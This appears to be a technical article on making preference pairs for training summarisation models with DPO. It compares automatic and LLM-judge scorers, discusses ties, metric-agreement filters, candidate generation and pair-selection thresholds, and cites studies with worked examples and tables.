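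One article criticises Florida governor Ron DeSantis, and the team lists three of its key points. A weak summary includes two of these, reverses the third by praising DeSantis's election police proposal, and adds advice to Donald Trump from the right-leaning side. Its coverage is 2/3 because it includes two of the three listed points, and its faithfulness is 2/4 because the source supports two of its four points. The full test has 370 summaries of 50 articles. The human labour cost $75, or $15 for each of the five students.

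For each scorer, the team calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking by score matches the ranking by true quality. They also calculated how often the better of two summaries of the same article got the higher score. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) had already used this kind of pairwise test on 373 source sentences, each paired with a consistent and an inconsistent summary sentence.

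A scorer's ratings can correlate highly with true faithfulness and still order pairs badly. Suppose two summaries of an easy article have true faithfulness of 0.9 and 1.0, and the scorer gives them 5 and 4. Two summaries of a hard article have true faithfulness of 0.2 and 0.3, and get 2 and 1. The scorer orders both pairs wrongly, but the Spearman correlation is 0.6 because it scores the easy article's summaries above the hard article's. This doesn't help with building pairs, since DPO only compares summaries of the same document. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, draw the same distinction for scorers of machine translation, between correlation over all translations and correlation among translations of the same source.

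The table gives a selection of the results. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly.

| Scorer | Quality | Correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (recall) | Coverage | 0.53 | 82% |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | Coverage | 0.47 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B judge | Coverage | 0.73 | 75% |
| AlignScore | Faithfulness | 0.65 | 77% |
| MiniCheck | Faithfulness | 0.58 | 75% |
| ROUGE-L (precision) | Faithfulness | 0.33 | 71% |
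| Qwen2.5-14B judge | Faithfulness | 0.62 | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B judge | Faithfulness | 0.74 | 34% |
| SummaC | Faithfulness | −0.02 | 32% |
| FineSurE | Faithfulness | 0.08 | 22% |

The Llama judge has the highest correlation for faithfulness in the table but orders only a third of the pairs correctly. Choosing a scorer by correlation would favour it over AlignScore, which orders 77% correctly. On coverage, the two older metrics order more pairs correctly than the Qwen judge despite much lower correlations, although the margins of error overlap (about five points either way for ROUGE and for Qwen).

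### Why the Qwen judge scored 52%

The Qwen judge supplied the scores for the training pairs, but its 52% on faithfulness is barely better than guessing. Ties are the most likely explanation. The judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, so two summaries of the same article often get the same score. Ri and colleagues don't state how they counted ties in this test, but they seem to have counted them as errors, since it is hard to see how else a judge with a correlation of 0.74 could get two thirds of the pairs wrong. In that case, a judge that ties on 31% of pairs and orders three quarters of the rest correctly would score 52%.

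Ties on this scale are common. Deutsch and colleagues found that scorers based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave tied scores to between 47% and 70% of translation pairs from the same source, while two metrics that output decimals tied on at most about 1%. FineSurE and SummaC may have had the same problem in the political test. FineSurE has a language model mark each summary sentence as correct or incorrect, so a one-sentence summary can score only 0 or 1. SummaC-Conv can give different summaries identical scores when no single source sentence entails them, because every entailment score then falls into the lowest bins.

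The faithfulness prompt is partly responsible for the judge's lower accuracy on faithfulness, because it also penalises omissions. Its scores ordered 67% of pairs correctly by coverage, so they measured coverage better than faithfulness. Ties cannot fully explain the lower accuracy, because the same judge ordered 75% of coverage pairs correctly on the same five-point scale.

Human raters nevertheless found the model more faithful after training on these scores. This would be surprising if 48% of the labels had been wrong. Wrong labels push the model in the opposite direction from right ones, so labels that are 52% right give a net push only 4% as strong as perfect labels would, while labels that are 75% right give one 50% as strong. But tied pairs drop out of training because they have no chosen summary, so the remaining labels were probably right more than 52% of the time.

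The coverage scores must have helped too, because adding supported points raises faithfulness even if the model removes no false ones. In the human evaluation, the extra supported points alone would account for a little over half of the rise in the overall share of supported points.

The simplest way to reduce ties is to use more of the judge's output. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible one. G-Eval, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), takes the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities:

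$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s)$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 5 for one summary, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another. It would output "4" both times, but the weighted scores are 4.1 and 4.4.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared a judge's most probable score with its probability-weighted average score, using chatbot answers with known human preferences. On a nine-point scale, the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. The weighted average favoured the better answer in 72% and 69% of those tied pairs. Using it raised overall accuracy, with half credit for ties, from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama. On a 99-point scale, the most probable scores still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs. Asking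 the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring often made the weighted average less accurate, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score.

A scorer's good results on constructed summaries do not guarantee good training pairs. ROUGE recall ordered 78% of coverage pairs correctly and ROUGE precision ordered 71% of faithfulness pairs correctly, yet Ri and colleagues got worse summaries when they replaced the Qwen judge with ROUGE in training. One reason may be that they averaged recall and precision. Recall ordered only 39% of faithfulness pairs correctly and precision only 44% of coverage pairs, so the two measures counteracted each other. The constructed summaries also range from perfect to mostly false, while several summaries by one model tend to be more alike and harder to rank.

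It therefore makes sense to test a scorer on the model's own candidates as well. If people compare 200 pairs and the scorer agrees with them on 75%, the standard error is about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful scorer from one that picks at random. The test should record ties separately from wrong orderings, because a tie only removes one pair from the training data, while a wrong ordering trains the model to prefer the worse summary.

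### Keeping only the pairs on which scorers agree

A team without one good scorer can combine several weak ones. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv, which need little compute and work on different principles. The two scores are on different scales, so averaging them would require choosing weights. Instead, the researchers used only the rankings, and kept a pair for training only if both metrics ranked the same summary higher.

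The experiment needed no reference summaries or human labels, only source documents from two datasets, BBC news articles and Reddit posts from TL;DR. The four models ranged from BART, with 406 million parameters, to a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote two very similar summaries of each document and was then trained with DPO on the filtered pairs. AlignScore, which was not used to choose the pairs, scored the results from 0 to 100. On news, BART's score rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while the DeepSeek model, which started at 82.5, gained only 0.7.

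To find out what the filter contributed, Ye and colleagues also trained models on the labels of each metric alone and on the labels of both metrics without the filter. They used four models, two datasets and two ways of generating the pairs, for a total of 16 settings. The table shows four of these, in which both summaries in a pair came from the same search for high-probability text.

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, no filter | Both, with filter |
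|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J, Reddit | 89.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek, Reddit | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.9 |

Training on a single metric lowered the model's AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs, while training on both metrics never lowered it, with or without the filter. The filter raised the score further in 11 of the 16 settings. Its average benefit was 1.5 points, but the median was only 0.7, and most of the average came from three large gains on news, two for BART and one for GPT-J. On Reddit posts, the filter slightly lowered the score for both of those models. Adding a second metric was therefore more dependable than adding the filter. No human raters checked these results, and AlignScore is an entailment metric like SummaC, so the two may miss some of the same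 errors.

The filter removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. Losing them can be worthwhile because the remaining labels are more accurate. If two metrics each order 70% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, both are right on 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). They agree on 58% of pairs, and about 84% of those labels (49/58) are right, so the filter cuts the error rate from 30% to 16%. To end up with the same number of pairs, the team must generate about 1.7 times as many, which takes more computing time but no human labour. A third independent metric of the same accuracy would raise label accuracy to 93% but leave only 37% of the pairs.

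In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a sentence that confuses one metric may well confuse the other. Let $p$ be the average accuracy of the two metrics and $d$ the share of pairs on which they disagree. In each disagreement exactly one of them is right, so both are right on $p - d/2$ of all pairs, and

$$\text{accuracy of the kept labels} = \frac{p - d/2}{1 - d}$$

Two independent metrics, each 70% accurate, would disagree on 42% of pairs, more than Ye and colleagues observed for any model. If their metrics were 70% accurate, the observed disagreement rates would mean that 77% to 82% of the kept labels were right. If two metrics made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the filter would remove nothing.

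Low disagreement can also mean that both metrics are accurate. Independent metrics that were each 82% accurate would disagree on about 30% of pairs. The disagreement rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Ye and colleagues did not measure how often their two metrics were wrong together. Another team could measure this with a few hundred human-labelled pairs.

Metrics of different kinds are more likely to make different mistakes. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, found that question-answering and entailment metrics carry complementary information, and that combining them works better than using either alone. Ye and colleagues left out question-answering metrics because of their cost and because they need a question-writing model trained on the same dataset, and no such model existed for TL;DR.

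SummaC ordered only 32% of the political pairs correctly, but it was useful as half of the filter on news and Reddit posts. SummaC matches single sentences, so it is poorly suited to the political summaries, which compress several opinion pieces into one sentence. A scorer's performance in one domain is a poor predictor of its performance in another.

### Coarse scores, fine scores and the choice of quality

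A better scorer should produce a better model. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* by changing only the scorer. Thirteen models summarised 14,000 documents from seven sources, including news, medical papers and meeting transcripts. The team scored the summaries in four ways, built 92,000 pairs from each set of scores, and trained Llama3-8B on each set of pairs with DPO. The pairs are not on-policy, because the summaries came from other models.

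The first scorer was Llama3-8B itself, which gave each summary one overall mark from 1 to 5. The second was the larger Llama3-70B, which did the same. In the third version, Llama3-70B gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness (also called coverage) and conciseness (the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact). In the fourth, Llama3-70B used FineSurE to check individual sentences and key facts, which produced percentages instead of marks. The team averaged the scores when there were several.

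Human raters then checked 70 summaries from each trained model. The second column of the table shows how well each scorer's ratings correlated with human ratings on a separate dataset.

| Scorer used for the pairs | Correlation with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before DPO) | n/a | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| 8B judge, one mark | 0.358 | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
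| 70B judge, one mark | 0.470 | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| 70B judge, three marks | 0.589 | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| 70B judge, sentences and key facts | 0.649 | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |

Training with the weakest scorer made the model less faithful than it was before. When trained with the most fine-grained scores, Llama3-8B beat the untrained Llama3-70B on all three qualities, including faithfulness, where the larger model scored 0.953. The automatic evaluation also ranked this version of Llama3-8B first, but it used FineSurE, the same method that had selected the model's training pairs, so the human ratings are better evidence.

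Asking the 70B judge for three marks instead of one raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.470 to 0.589 but made the trained model no better on average. The distribution of the scores explains this better than their accuracy. On the coarse scale, the judge gave almost every summary by a modern language model at least a 4, so most rejected summaries came from three older models, including BART. These models supplied 74% of rejected summaries when the judge gave one mark and 81% when it gave three. Llama3-8B was therefore mostly learning not to write like models it already outperformed. When the scores were percentages, the older models' share fell to 31%, and many pairs compared a better modern summary with a worse one. FineSurE did badly on Ri and colleagues' one-sentence summaries, but most summaries here were long enough for sentence counts to vary.

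Song and colleagues also used the fine scores to choose pairs for one quality at a time, and trained a separate model on each set. The figures below come from the automatic evaluation.

| Pairs chosen for | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness only | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness only | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
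| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Each model did best on the quality used to select its pairs, but usually got worse on another. The model trained for conciseness lost nine points of completeness, and the one trained for completeness became less faithful. The model trained on the average of the three scores was only about one point less faithful than the one trained for faithfulness alone, and its completeness improved, whereas training for faithfulness alone slightly reduced completeness. Averaging the weights of the three single-quality models worked less well than training one model on the averaged scores.

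Ye and colleagues scored only factual consistency, and their models' summaries seem to have lost detail as a result. GPT-4o mini preferred the overall quality of the summaries from before DPO in seven of eight cases, largely because they contained more information. A team that needs both faithfulness and coverage should therefore score both. It also has to decide how to weight them. Song and colleagues weighted their three qualities equally and acknowledge that this may not be the best choice.

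## Generating candidates and selecting pairs

Once a team has a scorer, it needs to generate candidate summaries that differ in quality and choose which two the model should learn from.

### How the model writes its candidates

The decoding method turns the model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial summaries at once, extends each with every possible next token and retains the most probable results. Both methods produce the same output each time they run on the same document. Random sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it can produce as many different summaries as the team wants.

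The temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one token is four times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as probable at 0.5 and only twice as probable at 2. Many teams add top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Setting $p$ to 0.95 removes the long tail of unlikely tokens.

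Random sampling makes summaries less faithful, but the size of the drop depends on the model. Ye and colleagues measured this with AlignScore on BBC news before any DPO training. BART scored 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling. Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model, scored 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3. On Reddit posts, sampling lowered the Llama model's score by less than eight points. Sampling from an older model may therefore produce mostly bad summaries, while a newer model can still produce several good ones.

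Diverse beam search penalises a beam for repeating words that other beams have chosen. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, used it to get ten candidate summaries from each of two models for long scientific and clinical documents. Earlier work on shorter documents had got better results with ordinary beam search, but Adams and colleagues suggest that variety may help more when summaries are long and can differ in more ways.

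### The return on more candidates

If the scores of one model's summaries of a single document are normally distributed, the best of $N$ candidates scores, on average, $c_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where $c_N$ depends only on $N$. For nine candidates, $c_9$ is about 1.49.

That is the gain in score, and the gain in quality is smaller because the scorer makes mistakes. Let $s$ be a candidate's score and $q$ its true quality, both in standard deviations from their means for that document. If their correlation is $\rho$, then

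$$q = \rho\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest $s$ does nothing for $\varepsilon$, which averages zero, so the expected gain in quality is $\rho\, c_N$. With a correlation of 0.65, the best of nine is 0.65 × 1.49, or about 0.97, standard deviations better than an average candidate.

| Candidates | Expected best score | Expected true quality of that candidate |
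|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.97 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.46 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.78 |

Going from nine candidates to 18 doubles the compute needed for generation and scoring and adds about 0.2 standard deviations to the gain. Using 200 candidates takes 22 times as much compute as using nine and does not quite double the gain. Raising the scorer's correlation from 0.65 to 0.75 would give a gain of 1.11 standard deviations with nine candidates, the same as using about 14 with the weaker scorer.

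These figures rest on three assumptions. The candidates must be independent draws, as in sampling but not beam search. The scores must be roughly normally distributed, which is impossible on a five-point scale with many ties. The correlation must also hold among summaries of the same document, so the pairwise test by Ri and colleagues is a better guide than their overall correlations. Under the same assumptions, a scorer with correlation $\rho$ orders a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. For a correlation of 0.65, this is 73%, slightly below what AlignScore achieved on faithfulness.

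The correlation must also stay the same at the top of the range, and this assumption is the most likely to fail in a large pool. If the scorer has a flaw, such as overrating lists of names, one summary in 200 may happen to benefit from it and will be ranked first.

The best temperature also depends on the size of the pool, with smaller pools favouring lower temperatures. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the average quality by half a standard deviation and makes the spread 30% wider. With a perfect scorer, and measuring in original standard deviations above the original mean, the best of nine would fall from 1.49 to 1.43, while the best of 50 would rise from 2.25 to 2.42.

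### Six candidates for one document

Suppose a team's model writes six summaries of one article. An LLM judge rates coverage from 1 to 5, using probability-weighted scores, and AlignScore rates faithfulness from 0 to 1. If the team added the raw scores, coverage would almost entirely determine the total because its scale is wider. The team therefore converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all candidates across all documents. In this example, coverage has an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while faithfulness has an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

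| Candidate | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coverage, converted | Faithfulness, converted | Combined (average) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.75 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.25 | 96 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.80 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.00 | 66 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.75 | 60 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 62 |
| E | 3.0 | 0.65 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 50 |
| F | 2.5 | 0.60 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.50 | 38 |

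The averages and standard deviations come from the whole dataset, which matters because standardising the scores within each document would make six nearly identical summaries look as spread out as these. A minimum gap would then no longer filter out anything.

Best-versus-worst selection takes A as chosen and F as rejected, with a score gap of 2.75. But A is two and a half times as long as F, so the model could learn from this pair just to write longer summaries. If the team caps the length ratio at 1.5, A can be paired only with B, and the gap between them is 0.25. Doubling the weight on faithfulness would make A, B and C tie at 1.0, so the order of A and B depends partly on the weights. A minimum gap of 1 excludes this pair. The widest remaining gap is 1.75, between B and E, and B is better on both qualities. With a minimum gap of 2, no pair would qualify, and the team would drop the article.

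A minimum gap makes labels more accurate. In the model of the previous subsection, when two candidates' scores differ by $d$ standard deviations, the higher-scoring one is truly better with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.65, this is 62% for a gap of 0.5, 73% for a gap of 1, 89% for a gap of 2 and 97% for a gap of 3. Best-versus-worst selection from nine candidates gives gaps of about 3 on average, and about 95% of its labels would be right, compared with 73% for random pairs. A mediocre scorer can therefore produce good training labels if the team uses it only where its verdict is clear.

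Many published pairs would fail such a test. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five open preference datasets for chat models with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements probably come from nearly identical answers, and others from the reward model's mistakes.

The formula assumes that the scorer's errors are random. If a scorer consistently overrates long summaries, the widest gaps are the ones that length has inflated most, and requiring a minimum gap makes the bias worse, so a team needs the length rule as well. Covering more points usually takes more words, so a strict length limit also removes pairs with a real difference in coverage. The rule doesn't remove the bias completely either. If the chosen summary has 90 tokens and the rejected one has 60 in every pair,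 all the pairs pass and the model still learns to write longer summaries. Checking whether the chosen summary is the shorter one in roughly half the pairs would reveal this problem. A team could also match the number of claims instead of the number of tokens.

The length of the candidates can affect the summariser's faithfulness as well as the length of its output. When Adams and colleagues trained a summariser for relevance (overlap with the reference) on the four longest candidates for each document, relevance rose by 0.108 standard deviations and faithfulness by 0.009. With the four shortest, relevance rose by 0.085 and faithfulness by 0.106.

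### A current recipe with thresholds

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a complete set of rules of this kind, which they used to train two open Japanese and English chat models. The procedure was:

1. Sample four answers to each prompt from the SFT model, with a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95.
2. Have a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.
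3. Take the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If several tie for the highest score, pick one at random. If several tie for the lowest, pick up to two.
4. Keep the pair only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2.
5. Discard the pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

For safety prompts, the judge used a five-point scale, and pairs were kept only if the best score was above 3 and the gap was at least 1. The rules left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds, so these are a starting point and have not been shown to be optimal.

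A summarisation team can reuse the rules but should recalculate the gap. For a scorer with a correlation of 0.65, a two-point gap means that about 89% of labels are right if the scores for one document have a standard deviation of one point, but only 73% if the standard deviation is two points. The team can also use the hand-labelled pairs that test the scorer to find the gap at which its labels become reliable.

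### Whether to reject the worst candidate

The LLM-jp-4 recipe follows the usual practice of using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. Several recent studies have examined whether the model would learn more from a less extreme choice, but most used chat models, not summarisers.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the pool from five answers per prompt to 200. They trained four models on best-versus-worst pairs and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an LLM judge compares answers. Performance did not improve steadily with more candidates, and it often fell. The team then picked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained every model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points.

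The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points more than with best-versus-worst pairs. When the rejected answer was only one standard deviation below the chosen one, the win rate was 34.6%. Best-versus-worst pairs did not produce the best model, even though they gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss the team tracked, which suggests the two answers were too easy to tell apart.

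For large pools, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the answers and rejecting the worst of five random ones. With 400 answers per prompt, this raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%. They describe the worst of five as approximating the point two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it lies only 1.16 below on average. Rejected answers at either distance seem to work, and problems start further below the mean. The worst of 200 lies about 2.75 standard deviations below, compared with 1.49 for the worst of nine and 1.82 for the worst of 18. With pools of the size common in summarisation, a team can probably keep rejecting the worst candidate.

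The DPO loss may explain why models learn less from extreme rejected answers. It depends on the logarithms of the chosen and rejected probabilities, so halving the probability of the rejected text lowers the loss as much as doubling the probability of the chosen text. If the model would hardly ever write the rejected text anyway, halving its probability barely changes the model's behaviour. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by driving the rejected probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen probability. Both may even fall, which makes the model more likely to write other texts that appear in none of the pairs.

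Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters much more than that of the rejected one. They had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on different pairings and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. When they chose the best answer, the win rate was 36.5% if they rejected the worst and between 33.6% and 34.5% if they rejected any of the other three. When they rejected the worst answer, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best. In another test, they widened the gap between the answers by changing only the rejected ones, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

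Their mathematical argument starts from the share of chosen texts, $\pi_w$, and the share of rejected texts, $\pi_l$, that each possible answer makes up. If the two halves of each pair are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO raises the probability of summaries that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If two sets of rejected summaries differ only in kinds of summary that are almost never chosen, training on either produces nearly the same model.

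Pan and colleagues also found that plain SFT on the best answers achieved a win rate of 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from DPO with the same answers chosen and the model's own answers rejected. In the Reddit experiments, by contrast, training on winners alone did far worse than training on pairs. The source of the chosen texts probably explains the difference. Pan and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets and other models, so imitating them could teach the model something new. In the summarisation loop, the model could already write the chosen summary, so imitating it teaches the model less. The model still needs a rejected summary, but which of several bad ones it gets matters less.

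Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) also provide some direct evidence from summarisation in *TrueBrief*, where they made rejected summaries by inserting errors into good ones. For a model with half a billion parameters, SFT alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.73. Rejected summaries with false names and one rewritten sentence raised it to 0.77, but when the rewriting covered half or more of the summary, the score was 0.71, lower than with SFT alone. They suggest that when chosen and rejected texts differ too much, the model learns the style of the chosen text instead of its accuracy. Using three rejected summaries for each chosen one instead of one, in several versions of the loss, lowered the small model's score from 0.77 to 0.73 or 0.74 and made little difference to a three-billion-parameter model.

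### Similar and dissimilar pairs

Choi and colleagues always marked the beam-search summary as chosen, and got their best results when the rejected summary was a very different random sample. This is surprising because style can distract the model, so the two summaries should perhaps differ in as few words as possible. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with BART on XSum, the BBC news dataset, and also tested labels from their two metrics, with the agreement filter. One summary in every pair was the top beam-search result. The last two columns show AlignScore after training, from a baseline of 61.9.

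| Other summary in the pair | Word similarity (0–100) | Labels from the decoding rule | Labels from two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam-search summary | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy summary | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

Similar pairs gave both the best result and the worst, depending on the labels. The way DPO adds up token probabilities explains much of this. In the pair "The firm made a profit of £4m" and "The firm made a loss of £4m", the first four words have the same probability in both sentences, so they cancel in the DPO loss, and the training signal falls mainly on "profit" and "loss". The model therefore learns the fact that matters if the label is correct, but learns the error just as directly if the label is wrong. Two very different summaries also differ in length, phrasing and topic, so much of the signal goes to differences unrelated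 to accuracy.

The decoding rule cannot label similar pairs well. The best and second-best beam-search summaries had average AlignScores of 61.9 and 61.5, so always preferring the first is close to guessing, and right and wrong labels mostly cancelled out. The rule was usually right when it preferred a beam-search summary to a random sample, because random samples averaged only about 19. But these pairs were too easy, because BART had little to gain from learning to avoid text that it would not write with beam search.

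The fall to 36.3 with greedy summaries is harder to explain, because beam search was slightly more faithful than greedy decoding on average. *Rethinking DPO* describes an effect that may explain it. Two similar summaries share most of their wording, so lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the chosen one and lead the model to write something else.

This result may not hold for newer models. The random samples from BART were both dissimilar and very bad, so either property could explain the lower score of 72.0. Sampled summaries from a current model can differ widely in wording and still be good. The closest pair is also not always the best. Across four models and two datasets, with metric labels and the agreement filter, the second-best beam-search summary and the greedy summary were each the better partner in four of eight cases. Ye and colleagues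 suggest that a similarity of about 70 may be enough.

The best kind of pair may also depend on which quality the training is meant to improve. Adams and colleagues compared ways of selecting four summaries from a larger pool, using older ranking and contrastive losses instead of DPO. Sets with the widest score gaps improved relevance by 0.110 standard deviations, compared with 0.067 for the narrowest gaps. For faithfulness, the narrowest gaps did better, with a gain of 0.149 compared with 0.114 for the widest. The largest faithfulness gain, 0.179, came from combining unfaithful summaries to which the model assigned high probability with faithful ones to which it assigned low probability. Sets with the opposite pattern gained only 0.083.

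The unfaithful summaries in that experiment were references with deliberately inserted errors, so their labels were reliable even when the gap was small. This fits the BART results. Chemists checked 25 abstracts per system and found 3.24 errors per abstract before training on the hard selection and 1.90 after, but they ranked the new abstracts slightly lower for relevance. Results differed little between selection methods, and choosing four summaries at random did as well for relevance as choosing the widest gaps.

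For coverage, a team can pair the best and worst candidates and let them differ freely within the length limit. For faithfulness, it works better to pair two candidates with similar wording but clearly different scores. Such pairs are rare in a small pool, so finding them is a better reason to generate more candidates than getting a slightly higher top score.

### Documents to discard

Some documents produce no usable pair, either because all the candidates tie or because even the best one scores badly. Training on a bad chosen summary would make the model more likely to write it, so the LLM-jp-4 recipe requires the best candidate to score above 6. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered most, which supports using such a threshold.

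The source may also be faulty, as when a web page is missing half its text. In the chat datasets, Djuhera and colleagues found that prompt quality and answer scores were strongly correlated, but that filtering on either alone was not enough. They combined several signals to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting collection was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and produced models that did better on key benchmarks.

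Each of these rules can skew the training data. A fixed threshold removes more long or technical documents because their candidates tend to score lower, so the model is trained least on the documents it summarises worst. A team can detect this by recording the share of documents dropped for each type and length. Where that share is high, sampling more candidates per document may produce one that passes.

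Selecting the most informative documents seems to bring little benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of responses whose DPO log-ratios differ most. On chat tasks, with judges that included GPT-5, the resulting models had no consistent advantage in win rate over models trained on random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, whose scores on general benchmarks collapsed in some runs with random pairs. The method selected pairs before any judge had scored them, so the result is not evidence against requiring a minimum score gap. It does suggest that a team can sample documents at random after removing the unusable ones.

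## Pairs made without ranking candidates

Reranking requires a scorer that can distinguish a model's better summaries from its worse ones, and often a large pool of candidates. A team can avoid both by creating each pair of summaries so that one is likely to be better. It can use a different decoding method for each summary, have the model correct its own summary, or insert errors into a good summary.

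### Letting the decoding method decide

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reference summaries and then made one pair for each new document:

1. Write a summary with beam search and mark it as chosen.
2. Write another by random sampling and mark it as rejected.

They then trained the model on the pairs with DPO, which typically took about an hour and a half on one GPU. The method needs only two summaries per document and no scorer.

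The labels rely on beam-search summaries being more faithful, on average, than sampled ones. On Reddit posts, beam-search summaries from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had an average AlignScore of 89.2, while its ordinary samples averaged 57.7. For this model, the team sampled the rejected summaries at a temperature of 5, which lowered their average to 24.7. At that temperature, a token 32 times as probable as another becomes only twice as probable, so the output barely resembles a summary. After training, all three models tested scored between 0.4 and 4.3 points higher on AlignScore, on both Reddit posts and BBC news.

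Some labels can be wrong even when beam search has the higher average score. The table uses average scores that Ye and colleagues measured. The last column assumes that beam search's lead is normally distributed across documents with a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Model and dataset | Rejected summary | Average lead of beam search | Correct labels, if the spread is 20 |
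|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news | Random sample | 42.7 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | Random sample | 18.8 | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit | Random sample | 7.7 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit | Greedy summary | 0.7 | 51% |

The rule gets less accurate as models improve, because their samples come closer to their beam-search output. Raising the sampling temperature makes the labels accurate again, but only by making the rejected summaries so bad that the model learns little from them.

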